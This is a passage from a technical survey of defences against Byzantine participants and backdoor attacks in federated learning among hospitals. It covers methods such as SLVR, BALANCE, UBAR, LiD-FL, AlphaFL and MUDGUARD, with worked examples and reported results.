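The one backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues tried against FLTrust succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. In that attack, malicious participants train on images containing a trigger, then multiply their updates by the number of participants so that averaging doesn't dilute them. FLTrust undoes the multiplication by rescaling the updates. This weakens the attack but doesn't identify the trigger, so a backdoor that works without enlarged updates might still get through. Cao and colleagues expected that stronger attacks on FLTrust might exist.

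### Checking updates on participants' private data

The participants together hold the most representative data available. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests updates on some of these data and uses secure computation to hide both the data and the scores. For each update, the system picks a committee of 2f̂ + 1 participants at random. It scores the update by how much it changes the model's accuracy on each member's data, removes the highest and lowest scores, and averages the rest. It keeps the updates with the best average scores, except any updates that are unusually large.

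In the tests, 10 of 100 participants were Byzantine, and they adapted their attacks to each defence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73 per cent with SLVR and between 12 and 29 per cent with three simpler checks, such as limits on an update's size or direction. These checks relied on 10,000 public images, and none of them was FLTrust. On handwritten digits, the best of the three nearly matched SLVR, and under cruder attacks all the methods did about equally well.

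Private data also stay current. If new hospitals with different patients join, the committees can test updates on those patients' records, while a fixed public dataset becomes less representative. When Choi and colleagues changed the participants' data from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, the accuracy of earlier methods fell by as much as 30 per cent.

SLVR still relies on an honest majority, though. A committee of 2f̂ + 1 is meant to have more honest members than Byzantine ones, and most of the computers that run the secure computation must be honest too. For ten hospitals, f̂ can be at most 4, since f̂ = 5 would require a committee of 11.

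Even four Byzantine hospitals out of ten could be too many for SLVR. The committee would have nine members, at least three of them Byzantine. SLVR removes only f̂/2 scores from each end, which is two here, so at least one false score remains. In the worst case that Choi and colleagues consider, Byzantine members rate each other's updates +1 and honest updates −1. If the scores from honest members' data are +0.05 for honest updates and −0.1 for false ones, and three committee members are Byzantine, the remaining scores average +0.12 for a false update and −0.16 for an honest one. The server would keep the six highest-scoring updates, including all four false ones, and only the limit on size would restrain them. Removing four scores from each end would prevent this. The problem is much smaller with 100 participants, because a committee of 21 contains about two Byzantine members on average and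 the system removes five scores from each end.

### Past models as the reference

The server also has a record of its earlier models. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2022) proposed Robust-FL, which predicts the next model from this record and rejects participants' models that are far from the prediction.

The prediction comes from exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. The server keeps two running averages of the model w. The first, s₁, moves a fraction a of the way towards w in each round, and the second, s₂, moves the same fraction of the way towards s₁. The prediction is

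((2 − a)s₁ − s₂) / (1 − a).

Suppose a = 0.8 and a parameter has been rising by 1 every round and is now 10. The first average lags at 9.75 and the second at 9.5, and the formula gives 11, which continues the trend. The server measures how far each participant's model is from the prediction, sorts the distances into two groups, and averages the models in the closer group.

With 30 participants training on handwritten digits, accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent when 40, 50 or 60 per cent of them flipped their labels. Robust-FL also stayed close to the accuracy of unattacked training when half the participants were Byzantine and the honest ones had very different data, while Zeno was 15 to 30 percentage points less accurate. Under the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, Robust-FL beat most of the other defences by 10 to 15 points with 30 or 40 per cent attackers, but all the defences failed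 at 50 per cent. Accuracy also depended heavily on a. When half the participants flipped labels, accuracy after 30 passes was 96 per cent with a = 0.8, 83 per cent with a = 0.9, and below 45 per cent with values under 0.3.

Past models can't replace trusted data entirely. If training starts from a random model, the server may accept many false models in the first rounds, and its predictions then follow the attackers. Li and colleagues therefore train the first model on 10 to 20 clean images, which gives the server an initial basis for choosing between groups. Later predictions depend on the models the server has already accepted, so an attacker who stays in the closer group and shifts the model a little in each round also shifts the standard by which the server judges the next one.

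## Judging others by one's own data and keeping several models

Attackers may poison a server's reference data or gradually shift a reference built from past models. But each hospital has its own X-rays, which no other participant can alter, and can use them to decide whose models to accept. The hospitals then don't have to agree on one model. Alternatively, a server can keep several models, at least one of them sound, and let each hospital choose among them.

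### Accepting only similar or better models

*Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) calls filtering by similarity the dominant defence for training without a server. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version, UBAR, designed to work with any number of Byzantine participants.

Suppose a hospital using UBAR has a model with one parameter, currently 1.0, and its five neighbours send 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 8 and 9. If the hospital assumes that 60 per cent of its neighbours are honest, it keeps the three values closest to its own, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4. It then tests these three models on a random batch of its training data and keeps those whose loss is no higher than that of its own model. If only 1.2 and 1.4 pass, it averages them to 1.3, moves its parameter halfway there, to 1.15, and adds its own training step.

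If no neighbour passes the second test, the hospital still uses the candidate with the lowest loss, even though its own model is better. The hospital also has to know what share of its neighbours are honest. Guo and colleagues suggest that a participant without this knowledge should assume it has only one honest neighbour, and so keep only the closest model. A Byzantine neighbour could then send back an almost exact copy of the hospital's own model, which would do no direct damage but would stop the hospital from learning anything from the others.

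BALANCE, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, doesn't need an estimate of the honest share. In round t of T, participant i accepts neighbour j's model if

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ 0.3 × e^(−t/T) × ‖wᵢ‖.

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models after local training, and 0.3 is the default setting. The limit falls from 30 per cent of the length of the participant's own model at the start to 11 per cent at the end, because honest models should grow more alike. The participant averages the models it accepts and gives this average the same weight as its own model, so in one round its neighbours can move its model by at most 15 per cent of its length at the start and 5.5 per cent at the end.

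Fang and colleagues proved that the error stays within a limit however many participants are Byzantine, as long as the honest ones stay connected to each other. But one term in this limit is proportional to the weight that a participant gives its neighbours, so the limit is lowest for a participant that ignores them all. The proof also assumes that each participant's gradients are, on average, correct for everyone's data, in which case a hospital could find a good model by itself if it trained for long enough. The proof therefore shows that the harm from collaboration is limited, but it doesn't show that collaboration helps.

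### Tests with many Byzantine participants

The evidence that it helps is experimental. Fang and colleagues had 20 participants train models on handwritten digits, with each participant linked to ten others. Four participants were Byzantine and used one of seven attacks. The table shows the highest percentage of test images that any honest participant's model misclassified. In the uneven setting, each participant had images of only three of the ten digits.

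| Rule | No attack | Worst attack | Uneven data, no attack | Uneven data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 91 | 10 | 91 |
| Median | 14 | 66 | 56 | 89 |
| UBAR | 14 | 90 | 42 | 91 |
| BALANCE | 10 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

Participants that trained alone had an error rate of up to 29 per cent in the standard setting, so BALANCE preserved most of the benefit of collaboration. Even a little collaboration helped. When attackers sent random noise, the highest error rate was 10 per cent if participants gave their neighbours a tenth of the weight, and 5 per cent if they gave them nine-tenths.

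BALANCE was the only method that withstood attack when half the participants were Byzantine. It also withstood an attack designed against it when 16 of the 20 participants were Byzantine, although each honest participant then had at most three other honest ones to learn from.

UBAR had done better in tests by its designers, Guo and colleagues, who started with 30 honest participants and added Byzantine ones until half of the network was Byzantine. Only UBAR still trained correctly under all three attacks they tried. However, all participants drew their data from the same distribution, and the honest ones knew that at least 40 per cent of their neighbours were honest. In Fang and colleagues' tests, one attack that corrupted training data raised UBAR's error rate to 90 per cent when only a tenth of the participants were Byzantine. There is also no proof that every honest participant using UBAR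 will end up with an accurate model.

### Backdoors that pass the checks

A newer benchmark is much less favourable to both methods. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against backdoors in a network of 20 participants, each again with ten neighbours. Only three were malicious, and they attacked only between rounds 30 and 60. The table shows how often the trigger worked, in per cent, on the most affected honest participant.

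| Attack | Participants' data | CIFAR-10, BALANCE | CIFAR-10, UBAR | Traffic signs, BALANCE | Traffic signs, UBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Similar | 51 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Neurotoxin | Different | 55 | 23 | 51 | 7 |
| A3FL | Similar | 49 | 80 | 46 | 5 |
| A3FL | Different | 50 | 82 | 46 | 26 |
| IBA | Similar | 73 | 72 | 47 | 5 |
| IBA | Different | 86 | 81 | 57 | 40 |

Neurotoxin keeps its changes to the model small, while A3FL and IBA also adjust the trigger during training to make the false models harder to filter out. On CIFAR-10, IBA succeeded at least 68 per cent of the time against every defence. Fang and colleagues had found a success rate of only 1 to 2 per cent against BALANCE, but they used a simpler backdoor attack.

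Tests on clean X-rays don't reveal backdoors, and comparing a neighbour's model with the hospital's own becomes less useful over time. Each time the hospital accepts a slightly corrupted model, its own model picks up part of the backdoor, so the next corrupted model differs less from its own. UBAR's stricter filter blocked more attacks on traffic-sign recognition, but it also rejected useful models. When participants held different data, the worst-served participant's model recognised 80 to 83 per cent of signs with UBAR and 87 to 91 per cent with BALANCE.

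Bouchiha and colleagues also tested a version of BALANCE whose limit depends on the median distance of the models received and never rises between rounds. This version was one of the two most consistent defences, but IBA still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. Using the median also makes an honest majority necessary again. If most of a hospital's neighbours are Byzantine, they can send near copies of its own model to lower the limit until the hospital rejects its honest neighbours.

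### Training alone

A hospital that trusts nobody can train a model alone. It can also join the collaboration while training its own model, test both models on X-rays held back from training, and use the better one. This protects it against ordinary sabotage without any assumption about the other participants, but the protection depends on how well the test detects a damaged model.

The hospitals that most need the collaboration are the least able to test models reliably, because they have the least data. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 X-rays and nine others have 100 each. If all are honest, collaboration gives the large hospital access to 1.9 times as many X-rays as it has, and each small one 19 times as many. Suppose each also holds back 30 per cent of its X-rays for testing, as the centres in the Cancer AI Alliance do. If one model is 80 per cent accurate, another is 70 per cent accurate,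 and their mistakes are independent, the worse model will do at least as well as the better one on the large hospital's 300 test images about 0.3 per cent of the time. On a small hospital's 30 test images, this will happen more than a fifth of the time.

A small hospital also has a poor model to compare others with. Its own model may be far from the best one just because it has few X-rays, so a strict limit on distance would exclude good models and a loose limit would admit false ones. It could ask other hospitals to test models for it, as in Choi and colleagues' system, but then it would again depend on an honest majority.

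Training alone can still be the worse choice, as it was for the Hungarian hospital in Malkani's tests.

### Personal models

A hospital can also choose something between training alone and full collaboration. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, studied personal models that minimise

(1 − λ) × own loss + λ × average loss of the honest participants.

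With λ = 0 the hospital trains alone, and with λ = 1 it collaborates fully. To see what determines the best λ, they first considered a simpler task, in which each participant estimates the average of some measurement among its own patients. Their formula is

λ = v / ((1 + κ)v + D² + κΔ²).

Here v is roughly the squared error that the hospital would expect from its own data alone. It equals (1 − 1/h)σ²/m, where h is the number of honest participants, m is the number of patients per participant and σ² is the variance between patients. D is the difference between the hospital's true average and the honest participants' overall average, Δ² is the variance between the honest participants' true averages, and κ again measures the weakness of the aggregation rule.

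Suppose two of ten hospitals are Byzantine, κ is 0.33 (the lowest value possible in this case), σ² is 100 and Δ² is 4. If a hospital has 20 patients and its true average differs from the overall one by 2, it should set λ to 0.39. If the difference is 4, λ falls to 0.19. If the difference is 2 but every hospital has 200 patients, λ falls to 0.07. If κ is instead 2.7, the published bound for the trimmed mean, the first λ falls from 0.39 to 0.14.

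In a simulation with 600 participants, 150 of them Byzantine, the best λ halved the error compared with using only local data. Allouah and colleagues conclude that full collaboration is rarely best when some participants are Byzantine and data differ between participants, and that a participant with a simple enough task often does better alone.

However, a hospital can't calculate λ exactly, because D and Δ² depend on which of the others are honest. The method also uses a robust aggregation rule, so f must be below n/2. Without an honest majority, κ has no upper limit and λ approaches zero, which means the hospital trains alone.

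### Keeping a list of models

List-decodable learning, in which trusted data pick a good answer from a short list, offers a way to keep collaborating without an honest majority. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, applied the idea to federated learning, but let the participants judge the models on their own data. The server keeps a list of q models, and each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one participant, both at random, and sends the model to that participant.
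2. The participant trains the model on its data and returns an update. A Byzantine participant may return anything.
3. The server applies the update and adds the resulting model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
4. Every participant votes for one model. Honest participants vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own held-back data.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

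The server must be honest and must know a lower limit for the honest share α, which determines how long the list has to be. With q + 1 models, the least popular one can get at most 1/(q + 1) of the votes. If all honest participants vote for the same model, it gets at least a share α. It is therefore safe if α is greater than 1/(q + 1), which is true for any whole number q that satisfies

q ≥ ⌊1/α⌋,

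where the brackets mean rounding down. If 30 per cent of participants are honest, 1/α is 3.33, so the server needs a list of three. During the vote there are four models, and the least popular gets at most 25 per cent of the votes, less than the honest 30 per cent. A list of two would not be enough. There would be three models in each vote, and the Byzantine participants could give 35 per cent to each of the other two and eliminate the honest choice.

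If three of ten hospitals are honest, the sound model gets their three votes. The seven Byzantine hospitals cannot give three votes to each of the other three models, so one of those gets at most two and the server drops it. If more than half of the participants are honest, the server needs a list of only one model, and each vote is a choice between the old model and the new one.

### When honest participants prefer different models

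This protection depends on the honest participants voting together. Suppose two of the three honest hospitals treat adults and the third treats children, and the list contains a good model for each group. The adult model gets two votes and the children's model gets one. The seven Byzantine hospitals split their votes three and four between the other two models, so the server drops the children's model. The adult hospitals still have a sound model, but the children's hospital may have none that suits its patients.

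The attackers can also try to eliminate the adult model. They submit a false model that works well for children and badly for adults, and the children's hospital votes for it. The adult model now has only two votes. The attackers add two votes to the false children's model, then give three votes to one of the remaining models and two to the other, which ties with the adult model for last place. If the server breaks the tie against the adult model, the adult hospitals have no sound model left.

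A longer list would protect minorities. With ten models on the list, each vote has 11 models but only ten voters, so at least one model gets no votes and the server never has to drop a hospital's favourite. But training would be very slow, because the server would pick a particular hospital's favourite in one round out of ten and give it to that hospital in a tenth of those rounds. Each hospital would therefore improve its own favourite only once in a hundred rounds on average. Liu and colleagues assume that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, and leave differing data for future work.

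### Are ten participants enough?

Even with similar data, honest participants can vote for different models because their tests are imprecise. Liu and colleagues' theorem allows for this. Let p be the probability that a participant measures a model's loss to within η of its true value, and let δ be the highest acceptable chance that the vote goes wrong in one round, meaning that the server drops the best model when all the others are worse by at least 2η. The theorem requires

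n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(αp^(q+1) − 1/(q+1)))

and then guarantees the result with a probability of at least 1 − δT over T rounds.

With α = 0.3, q = 3 and perfect tests (p = 1), the formula requires n ≥ 10 ln(1/δ). Ten participants are enough only if δ is at least 0.37, and the guaranteed probability of success then falls to zero by the third round. For a 99 per cent chance of success over 1,500 rounds, the number used in some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the formula requires 120 participants.

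The proof understates the number of participants this method requires, because it contains a mistake. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which squares the margin between the expected honest vote and the number of votes needed, but the last step leaves out the square. In this example the margin is one-sixth of the honest participants, so correcting the mistake raises the requirement about sixfold, from 120 participants to 716.

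When tests are perfect, however, the theorem requires more honest participants than necessary. If every honest participant always recognises the best model, they all vote for it, and counting the votes shows that three honest hospitals out of ten are enough.

The main difficulty for ten hospitals is that their tests are imperfect, and all three honest hospitals must vote for the same model to be sure of keeping it. Each must measure the loss of four models accurately. If p is the chance of measuring one loss accurately and the errors are independent, the chance that all three hospitals succeed is p¹². With p = 0.99, this is 89 per cent, which leaves up to an 11 per cent chance of losing the best model in any round where the others are clearly worse. If η is a tenth of the largest possible loss, a formula in Liu and colleagues' appendix shows that holding back about 1,060 X-rays is enough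 for a hospital to reach p = 0.99, but many small hospitals don't have that many.

Progress is also slow. In this example, the server picks the best model with probability one-third and an honest participant with probability 0.3, so only about one round in ten is certain to be useful. The error that remains after long training is proportional to q/α, which is 10 here, compared with 1.1 when 90 per cent of participants are honest.

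### Experiments with a Byzantine majority

Liu and colleagues compared LiD-FL with the mean, the median, the geometric median and a mean that limits the size of updates. They ran the training with 35 participants, on 62 classes of handwritten letters and digits and on CIFAR-10. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy, in per cent, across six attacks.

| Data and model | Byzantine share | LiD-FL | Best of the four alternatives |
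|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, simple linear model | 40% | 57 | 24 |
| Handwriting, simple linear model | 60% | 55 | 2 |
| Handwriting, simple linear model | 80% | 49 | 1 |
| Handwriting, neural network | 40% | 74 | 5 |
| Handwriting, neural network | 60% | 71 | 1 |
| Handwriting, neural network | 80% | 58 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 60% | 50 | 9 |

None of these groups was large enough for the theorem to guarantee success, so LiD-FL worked better than had been proved. The 58 per cent figure comes from the A Little Is Enough attack, under which accuracy varied widely between the five runs. Against the other five attacks, the neural network's accuracy was 68 to 73 per cent even when 80 per cent of participants were Byzantine.

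LiD-FL did worse than the mean with limited updates when 60 per cent of participants were Byzantine and sent random noise, reaching 71 per cent accuracy on handwriting compared with 78 per cent. One reason may be that LiD-FL uses only one participant's training per round. In a further test, the server collected updates from all participants, grouped similar ones together, and applied the average of one randomly chosen group. This raised the lowest accuracy from 71 to 74 per cent.

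The attackers also tried to manipulate the vote, either by all voting for the worst model or by spreading their votes at random over every model except the best. Spreading the votes was usually less harmful, but it reduced accuracy from 72 to 60 per cent when combined with A Little Is Enough. Liu and colleagues did not test backdoors, which could be especially dangerous here. An attacker that receives a sound model can add a backdoor without raising the model's loss on clean data, and honest participants may then vote for the corrupted version.

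### What each hospital deploys

With UBAR or BALANCE, each hospital ends up with its own version of the model, which depends on whose models it accepted during training. A children's hospital can reject every model for adults, and no majority can overrule it. With LiD-FL, the children's hospital receives the same list of models as every other hospital and deploys the one that does best on its own X-rays. It can also compare these with a model it trained alone, which is useful if the others have voted to remove the only one that suited its patients.

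Even a small hospital can usually recognise crude sabotage in such a list, but it will often choose wrongly between models of similar quality. The longer the list, the more likely it is that one of the worse models will do well by luck.

The published studies measure this last step in different ways. Fang and colleagues report the highest error among the models that honest participants ended up with. Liu and colleagues calculate each listed model's average accuracy across all participants and report the highest average, so their results don't show how often a participant choosing on its own would pick the right model from the list.

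## Cryptographic checks and secure computation with a dishonest majority

A hospital can judge models by testing them on its own X-rays. Cryptographic checks instead show that a party did a calculation correctly, even when nobody else may see the numbers. Several cryptographic systems for federated learning are meant to protect against a dishonest majority, but this can mean a majority of the participants that send updates or of the computing parties, usually two or more servers, that combine them.

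### Secret sharing

Additive secret sharing is the simplest way to calculate with hidden numbers. The owner of a number splits it into shares, picking all but one at random and choosing the last so that the shares add up to the number. Suppose three hospitals have the updates 20, 5 and 12 and want to reveal only the total. They count modulo 100, so 0 follows 99, and each hospital sends one share to each of three servers.

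| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 63 | 85 | 72 | 20 |
| Hospital B | 41 | 17 | 47 | 5 |
| Hospital C | 90 | 38 | 84 | 12 |
| Total | 94 | 40 | 3 | 37 |

If servers 1 and 2 pool their data, they have two of hospital A's three shares, 63 and 85. The update could still be any number from 0 to 99, depending on the third share. But when each server adds up its own column and publishes the total, the three totals add up to 37, which is the sum of the three updates.

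Multiplying two hidden numbers x and y takes some preparation. The servers first generate shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, without any server learning the numbers themselves. They then reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and use the formula

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b).

They have shares of a, b and c and know everything else on the right-hand side, so each can calculate its share of xy. Any calculation can be built from additions and multiplications, but comparing two hidden numbers takes many of them. Finding a median requires such comparisons, so computing a hidden median takes much more work than computing a hidden mean.

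Secure computation already has practical uses. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to produce pay statistics on 166,705 employees of 114 companies that would not hand over their raw data.

### What an honest majority of servers provides

Additive sharing needs every share, so if server 3 doesn't publish its total, the others can't compute the result. If it publishes a total of 4 instead of the correct 3, the result becomes 38 and nobody notices the error.

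Shamir's secret sharing (1979) can solve both problems. To share the number 5 among four servers, the owner draws a line that starts at height 5 and has a random slope, say 3. The servers receive its heights at positions 1 to 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. One height reveals nothing about the shared number, but any two determine the line. If server 2 claims 12 instead of 11, the other three heights still fall on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so the honest servers can correct the false value.

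With only three servers, the heights 8, 12 and 14 show that somebody lied but not who. Zizheng Liu, in *Collaborative attacks extend*, describes a way to identify the liar. When the owner of a share sends it, the other parties help create an authentication tag for it. If someone later disputes the share, the receiver shows the tag, and the others vote on whether the sender or the receiver cheated. They exclude the cheat and start again. The vote is reliable only if most of the voters are honest.

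With an honest majority of computing parties, a protocol can guarantee output, meaning that the honest parties always receive the result, whatever the others do. For arbitrary calculations, this guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the parties be dishonest, or fewer than half if they have a broadcast channel that delivers the same message to everyone. When half or more are dishonest, a protocol can still keep the inputs private and ensure that any result is correct, but a dishonest party can stop it from finishing. Cryptographers call this security with abort.

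Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that even a fair coin flip is impossible when half the parties may cheat. Suppose two hospitals flip a coin over the internet to decide which of them will run the server. Hospital A sends 0 or 1 in a sealed form that it can't change later, hospital B replies with an open 0 or 1, and A then unseals its own. Hospital A wins if the numbers match. A knows the outcome before B does, so if it has lost, it can pretend its connection failed. If B then flips a coin alone to decide, A wins three times out of four.

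More rounds reduce this advantage but can't remove it. Cleve considered which result each party would settle on if the other quit at a given point. The two fallback results are independent at the start and agree at the end, so they must become linked in between, and a party can exploit this by quitting at the right moment. If honest parties always agree, some way of cheating shifts the probability of an outcome by at least 1/(8r + 2) in a protocol with r rounds, or 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds. The proof extends to larger groups because two halves of a group can act as the two parties. For more than two decades, the best known protocols allowed a much larger bias, proportional to 1/√r, according to Beimel, Omri and Orlov in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*.

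Cleve's theorem covers only coin flips, but other computations have the same problem. Cohen and Lindell (2017), in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, note that without an honest majority, neither guaranteed output nor fairness is always possible. Fairness means that dishonest parties get the result only if honest ones do. In a consortium, a dishonest server might therefore receive the new model and halt the run before the hospitals receive it. It could also halt only the rounds whose results it dislikes, and get another chance each time the others try again. The hospitals would at least notice a halt, whereas they might not notice a corrupted model.

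### Two limits that no protocol removes

Cryptographers compare a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that collects all the inputs, computes correctly and returns only the result. Even a perfect protocol can only match this party, so a correctly computed sum will still be wrong if participants submit false inputs.

The consortium can replace the mean with a more robust calculation. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) describes how two servers can run Krum on secret shares. One server learns the distances between updates but not the updates themselves. Participants upload at most about twice as much data as they would without this protection. The protocol returns the same result as ordinary Krum, so it tolerates the same number of Byzantine participants.

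The second limit is that the result itself can reveal a member's update. Suppose ten hospitals use a perfect protocol to add up their updates, and the sum for one parameter is 9.5. If nine of the hospitals collude and their own updates add up to 8.2, they know that the tenth sent 1.3. They can do this without breaking any encryption, and publishing the mean instead of the sum would not prevent it. Eight colluding hospitals would learn only the sum of the other two updates. In the Cancer AI Alliance, three centres could work out the fourth's update in this way, and in a consortium of two, each member always learns the other's update.

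A dishonest majority of participants can therefore threaten privacy even when the cryptography is flawless. The usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single participant's data can change the result much. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

### AlphaFL: one honest server out of two

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies security with abort to federated learning. Participants split their updates between two servers, and an attacker may control many participants and one server. The "dishonest majority" in the paper's title means two of the three parties that handle each update, namely the participant that sends it and one server. The protocol assumes that the two servers do not collude with each other, because they could combine their shares and read every update.

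An earlier two-server system, Elsa, keeps updates private but relies on the servers to calculate the result correctly. AlphaFL removes this weakness by attaching a tag to every shared number. The servers each hold half of a secret key α, and the tag for a number x is αx, which they also hold in shares. To change x to x + 1, a server would also have to raise the tag by α, which it doesn't know. The servers check the tags before accepting a result and stop if any are wrong. A participant also can't change its update after submitting it with valid tags, which is why Jiang and colleagues call this step input commitment.

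The running time depends on who calculates the tags. If servers and participants don't collude, each participant can know the whole key and quickly calculate its own tags. The servers catch false tags by checking a random combination of them, and with the settings used in the experiments, an error gets through less than once in a billion billion attempts. But a participant that colluded with a server could give it the key, which would let the server forge any tag. AlphaFL therefore has a second version in which participants never learn the key and calculate the tags jointly with the servers, which takes much longer.

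The servers also check the size of each update without seeing the update itself. Participants submit each parameter as 32 separate bits, which limits its range. The servers then calculate the squared length of the whole update and compare it with a limit. They multiply each update by a hidden 1 if it passes and a hidden 0 if it fails, so they learn how many updates passed but not which ones.

Two attackers can defeat this check, because the limit is the average length of all the updates in the round. Suppose eight honest hospitals send updates of length 1, and two attackers send updates of length 1,000 and 100. The average is 110.8, so the servers reject the longer false update but accept the other, which is 100 times as long as an honest one. Even without attackers, the limit rejects every honest update of above-average length. A limit based on the median length would be harder to manipulate,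 but only if a majority of the participants were honest.

Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of size limit to other researchers. They acknowledge that size limits don't stop some backdoors, especially those that affect only rare kinds of data. Their experiments measured speed and traffic but did not test resistance to poisoning. The table shows the results for one round with ten participants.

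| Parameters | Elsa | AlphaFL without collusion | AlphaFL with collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.4 seconds, 0.8 GB | 1.9 seconds, 0.8 GB | 29 seconds, 32 GB |
| 300,000 | 4.5 seconds, 2.5 GB | 5.6 seconds, 2.4 GB | 85 seconds, 97 GB |

The version of AlphaFL that assumes no collusion took 25 to 79 per cent longer than Elsa across all group sizes. The abstract gives this range right after describing protection against a dishonest majority, but the version that withstands collusion took 19 to 28 times as long as Elsa and sent 39 times as much data.

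These times exclude local training and the preparation of random numbers, and the test network ran at 10 gigabits per second, which is very fast. Traffic grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so ten hospitals training a model with ten million parameters would exchange about three terabytes per round to protect against collusion.

### MUDGUARD: a separate model for each group

*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with a dishonest majority of participants. Its servers sort the updates into groups without reading them and return a separate result to each group. The proof that no rule can withstand half the participants being dishonest assumed that the server returns a single result, so it doesn't apply here. If five hospitals send +1 and five send −1, MUDGUARD returns +1 to the first group and −1 to the second. The honest hospitals get the right answer whichever group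 they are in, and the servers don't need to identify them.

A round has five steps:

1. Each participant trains the model, adds noise for privacy and reduces its update to one bit per parameter, which shows only whether the parameter should rise or fall. It splits these bits into shares for the servers and publishes a fingerprint of its update.
2. The servers measure how similar each pair of updates is. If two updates with ten parameters agree on eight and disagree on two, their similarity is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.
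3. Each participant now has a list of its similarities to all the others. The servers put participants with similar lists into the same group, and leave a participant by itself if its list is unlike the rest.
4. The servers add up the updates in each group and send the total to the group's members.
5. The members combine the published fingerprints of their group and check that the result matches the fingerprint of the total.

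MUDGUARD allows any number of participants to be malicious and to collude with malicious servers. But it needs at least three servers, and fewer than half can be malicious, so with three servers at least two must follow the protocol. It therefore assumes an honest majority of servers instead of an honest majority of participants. AlphaFL needs only one honest server out of two, but it has no reliable defence when most participants send false updates.

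Attackers can still use the groups to spy on honest participants. If the servers mistakenly put one honest hospital in a group of attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's total to obtain the hospital's. An attacker can also behave well for a while to join the honest group and receive its results. Wang and colleagues rely on the noise from the first step to protect the honest updates in both cases.

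In tests on handwritten digits with 100 participants, 90 of them malicious, the honest group's model was 94 to 97 per cent accurate under seven attacks. Ten honest participants training together without attackers reached 97 per cent. With ten participants, six of them malicious, accuracy was 96 to 98 per cent. These participants had moderately different data, but when each participant's images were mostly of one digit, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent with or without attackers.

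Differences between honest hospitals also affect the grouping. A children's hospital among hospitals for adults might end up in a group of its own and gain nothing from the collaboration. Attackers whose invented X-rays produce fairly ordinary updates may join the honest group, where each has as much influence as an honest member. Wang and colleagues' main theorem about grouping assumes that updates follow a normal distribution, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that all honest participants end up together.

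The added time and traffic are moderate. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, one round took 48 seconds and used 5.9 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 24 seconds and 0.8 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning.

### CafCor: privacy from a curious server

Some consortia have only one server and don't want it to see their updates. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes a method called CafCor for this case. As in ordinary secure aggregation, each pair of participants masks its updates with shared secret numbers that cancel out in the total.

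In ordinary secure aggregation, these numbers are so large that the server can't tell one masked update from another. CafCor uses smaller ones, which obscure each update but still let the server recognise outliers. Every participant also adds independent noise that doesn't cancel out. This protects honest participants even if all the Byzantine ones reveal their shared secrets to the server.

The server then applies a robust rule. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, gives less weight to those furthest out in that direction, and repeats this several times. It returns the weighted average from the iteration where this largest variance was lowest. Like the other rules that judge updates only by comparing them, this one requires f to be below n/2. CafCor removes the need to trust the server with the data, but the server must still follow the protocol, since a dishonest one could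 send out any model.

For ten hospitals, the rule has the same bound on κ as the trimmed mean, rising from 0.8 with one Byzantine hospital to 36 with four. However, CafCor multiplies κ by the variance of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most, instead of by their total variance. The total can be many times larger in large groups, but six honest updates can vary in at most five independent directions. With four Byzantine hospitals out of ten, CafCor's error bound is therefore at least a fifth of the trimmed mean's.

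Small groups also gain less from the shared secrets. Ignoring constant factors, the noise causes (f + 1)/n times as much error as it would if every participant relied on independent noise alone. The ratio is 6 per cent with five Byzantine participants out of 100, but 50 per cent with four out of ten.

Allouah and colleagues tested a model of about 430,000 parameters with 100 participants. When five Byzantine participants acted without colluding with the server, accuracy was 83 per cent on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothing. Accuracy was the same with a fully trusted server and no attackers. When the Byzantine participants colluded with the server, accuracy on digits fell by eight percentage points. With independent noise alone, accuracy on digits barely exceeded 30 per cent.

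The formal privacy guarantee in these tests was very weak, though. Under differential privacy, one participant's data can change the probability of anything the server might observe by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare events. With ε at 26 or more, this factor is over 100 billion, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A stricter guarantee would need more noise, which would lower accuracy.

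### Private medians without a server

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses no server. Its participants form a tree of small committees that use secure computation to find the median of each parameter. The committees repeatedly count how many values are below some number and use the count to halve the range in which the median must lie, without ever sorting the values. Finding a median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts.

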